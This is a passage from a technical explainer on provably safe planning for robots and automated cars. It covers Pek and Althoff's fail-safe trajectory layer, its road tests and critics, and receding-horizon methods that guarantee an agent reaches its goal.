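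In this method, a short horizon makes the agent slower instead of less safe. The car in the example needs just over four seconds to stop from 15 metres per second. A check that covers only three seconds can never confirm that the car would stop from that speed, even on an empty road, so it would hold the car to about 10.8 metres per second. By contrast, the planner that approved driving towards the wall looked for collisions within its horizon and counted a plan as safe if it found none.

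Ordinary shields leave the agent more choice and can enforce requirements beyond staying in a safe region, such as "reach the charger within ten steps". But the online shield tested in SNAKE doesn't require a safe state at the end of its horizon, so it can't rule out traps.

### Fail-safe trajectories on the road

Pek and Althoff built a safety layer for automated cars on this principle. The car's ordinary planner, which may be a learned one, proposes an intended trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. The safety layer then works as follows:

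1. It computes every place that each other road user could occupy over the next few seconds if they obey the traffic rules.
2. It finds the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the car is still in an invariably safe state.
3. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the places others could occupy and ends in an invariably safe state. It tries braking first, and swerving if braking isn't enough.
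4. If it succeeds, it stores the safe part of the intended trajectory together with the fail-safe one, and the car may drive on.

The car usually doesn't carry out the fail-safe trajectory, because the layer verifies a new plan before the car reaches it. To save time, the layer optimises the forward motion first and then the sideways motion. The whole check took less than 40 milliseconds.

Similar designs put the fallback in other parts of the software. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each of a vehicle's behaviours to supply both a planned and a fail-safe trajectory, and checks the fail-safe one against the worst that other vehicles could do. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) builds safety into the planner, which follows its reference path only as closely as the obstacles allow.

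Pek's layer proves legal safety, which means that the planned motion cannot lead to a collision, whatever legal behaviour other road users choose. In the notation S, D ⊨ R, D is the assumption that everyone else obeys the law. Pek argues that absolute safety is impossible because another driver can always run into a stationary car. If a collision happens and the sensors and software worked, the proof shows that somebody else broke a rule.

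Pek and Althoff tested the layer in 127 drives with a BMW on a closed site. In some drives, they replaced the ordinary planner with one that chose random speeds and made the car swing from side to side. In one of these, the car accelerated towards a foam vehicle until the layer stopped it just in front. The car stayed safe in every drive. This is good evidence that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories, but weaker evidence that it would be safe in traffic, because every moving vehicle and pedestrian was simulated.

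Pek also tested the layer on a learned agent that changed lanes in ten simulated highway scenarios. The agent never crashed with the layer on, but when Pek switched the layer off after training, it crashed in nine of the ten. Like the agents in SNAKE, it had come to depend on the layer.

To find out how often the layer would intervene in real traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran the checks afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, the layer verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations, or 98.36%. They examined the other 101 by hand:

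| Why the check failed | Cases | Would intervening have been justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | yes |
| Uncertain measurements | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | no |
| Errors in the solver | 14 | no |
| A vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | no |

At nearly five checks a second, the 101 cases add up to about 21 seconds of a 21-minute drive. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. These results support the claim that the layer isn't overly cautious. But counting uncertain measurements as justified is generous, since the road may have been safe in those 18 cases. The layer also never controlled the car in this test, so the effect of its braking on the rest of the drive and the traffic behind is unknown.

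### When others leave the predicted set

The induction fails when another road user does something outside the predicted set. The prediction can adapt to a driver who has broken a rule, but only afterwards. The plan in memory assumed that the driver would obey, and there may be no safe plan for the new situation.

Pek discusses a recorded scene in which a man looking at his phone walks along the pavement and then steps into the road. The prediction normally assumes that pedestrians don't cross in front of moving cars, because doing so is illegal. Pek removed this assumption for the man in advance, so the layer accounted for him crossing and slowed the car in time. In real use, some other component would have to recognise pedestrians who might cross illegally. If it missed one, the car could hit them while following a legally safe plan.

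This was a common objection when the method appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, roboticist Noel Sharkey doubted that a car's sensors could tell whether someone is looking at a phone. Cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley argued that a system based on how people actually behave could prevent collisions that this one would permit. Designers can widen the set to include common offences, but every addition leaves the car less room to drive. If the set included everything physically possible, the car could hardly ever pass a pedestrian.

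John McDermid, who studies the safety of autonomous systems, pointed out that the planner and the checker will probably share sensors, so one wrong measurement can mislead both. The car may also mistake two vehicles for one and predict the movements of only one. Pek's layer deals with part of this by placing imaginary vehicles at the edge of the sensors' range, to allow for real ones that could appear there at any time, but that doesn't help when the sensors misread an object at close range.

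The definition of a safe state is another weak point. The layer counts a standstill in certain areas as safe, but Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist, objected that a stationary car on a motorway is often unsafe. The proof shows that the car won't be legally at fault, but its passengers may still be hurt.

### Plans that guarantee arrival but never deliver

A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies Pek's theorem, because if every check fails, it continues with its first fallback, which is to stay where it is. Benjamin Heydecker, who studies transport, expected the verification layer to cause low speeds and stop-go driving. McDermid noted that in one of the paper's tests, the car would be on a fail-safe path more than half the time.

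An agent can also keep moving and never arrive. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by route A in 60 seconds or by route B in 62, and trolleys can delay it by up to 15 seconds on either. It replans every five seconds and always takes the route that looks faster:

1. Both routes are clear, so it sets off along A.
2. After five seconds, a trolley appears ahead. A would now take 70 seconds, while going back and taking B would take 67. The robot turns round.
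3. It returns to the start and goes five seconds along B, where another trolley appears. A is clear again. B would take 72 seconds and A 65, so the robot turns round again.

If the trolleys keep coming and going in this way, the robot repeats the last two steps forever. It would have reached the goal if it had kept to any one of its plans.

If the agent has a safe plan at every moment, no collision can occur, because a collision happens at a definite moment. The same induction doesn't show that the agent will reach its goal, because each new plan can postpone the arrival, even if the environment never changes. For example, "wait one step, then go" reaches the goal just as surely as "go", but if every invocation returns the first plan, the agent waits forever. A deadline of ten steps doesn't prevent this if each invocation restarts the count.

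One fix is to carry the deadline over from one invocation to the next, like the risk budget. Route A takes at most 75 seconds, so the robot starts with a deadline of 75 seconds. After five seconds, it has 70 left and may switch only to a plan that is certain to finish within that time. Going back and taking B could take 5 + 62 + 15 = 82 seconds, so the robot stays on A and arrives in time.

For large problems, working out the worst case over the whole route may take too long. Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, in *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning for Dynamical Systems*, break the route into short stages in a way that still guarantees arrival:

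1. Before deployment, the designers divide the states into groups W₀, W₁, …, Wₚ, where W₀ contains the goal and a higher number means a greater distance from it.
2. For each group except W₀, they choose a target group with a lower number.
3. At runtime, the system synthesises a strategy that takes the agent from its present group to the target group, whatever the environment does within its assumptions.
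4. When the agent gets there, the system does the same for the next target.

The group number is a whole number that falls at every stage, so the agent reaches W₀ after at most p stages. The agent may wander within a stage, but the stage ends only when it is closer to the goal. The designers must also find a condition that excludes dead ends, states from which the next short problem has no solution. Every strategy must maintain this condition, which plays the same role for progress as invariably safe states do for safety. If the agent has several recurring goals, each needs its own division into groups.

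A road of 100 cells, any of which may be blocked, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements of obstacles, while a stage that covers five cells has only 32. In *Receding Horizon Control for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray describe the resulting software, in which a goal generator picks the next target, a trajectory planner solves the short problem, and a continuous controller steers the vehicle. The method covers properties including safety, progress and responses to events.

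In *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems*, Ding, Lazar and Belta consider a robot that must complete a task while collecting rewards that change over time and that it can see only as they appear. The robot plans the most rewarding path over a short horizon, takes the first step and plans again. Because collecting rewards could delay the task, each new path must end closer to completing it than the previous one did.

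If the robot plans four steps at a time and its first path ends nine steps from the goal, the second must end at most eight steps away, the third at most seven, and the tenth must reach the goal. Each later path must reach it in at least one step fewer than the path before, so the robot arrives within 13 steps. A suitable path always exists because the robot can fall back on the rest of its previous path and add one step towards the goal. This works because every action in the model has a single, known outcome. If the robot might slip, it could end up further away than planned.

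A change in the environment can also increase the distance. If somebody locks a door on the robot's route, the robot may have to start again with a longer deadline. If it restarts at most n times, and no deadline is longer than T, it arrives within (n + 1) × T. If the number of restarts has no limit, no rule for replanning can guarantee arrival.

Safety fallbacks can have the same effect. The needle moves away from its target when it retreats along its channel, and a car that swerves onto the hard shoulder has to wait for a gap before it can rejoin traffic. Pek's proof shows that the car stays safe on the shoulder for as long as necessary. To prove that it will also reach its destination, the designers must also assume that large enough gaps keep appearing, which no observation can refute.
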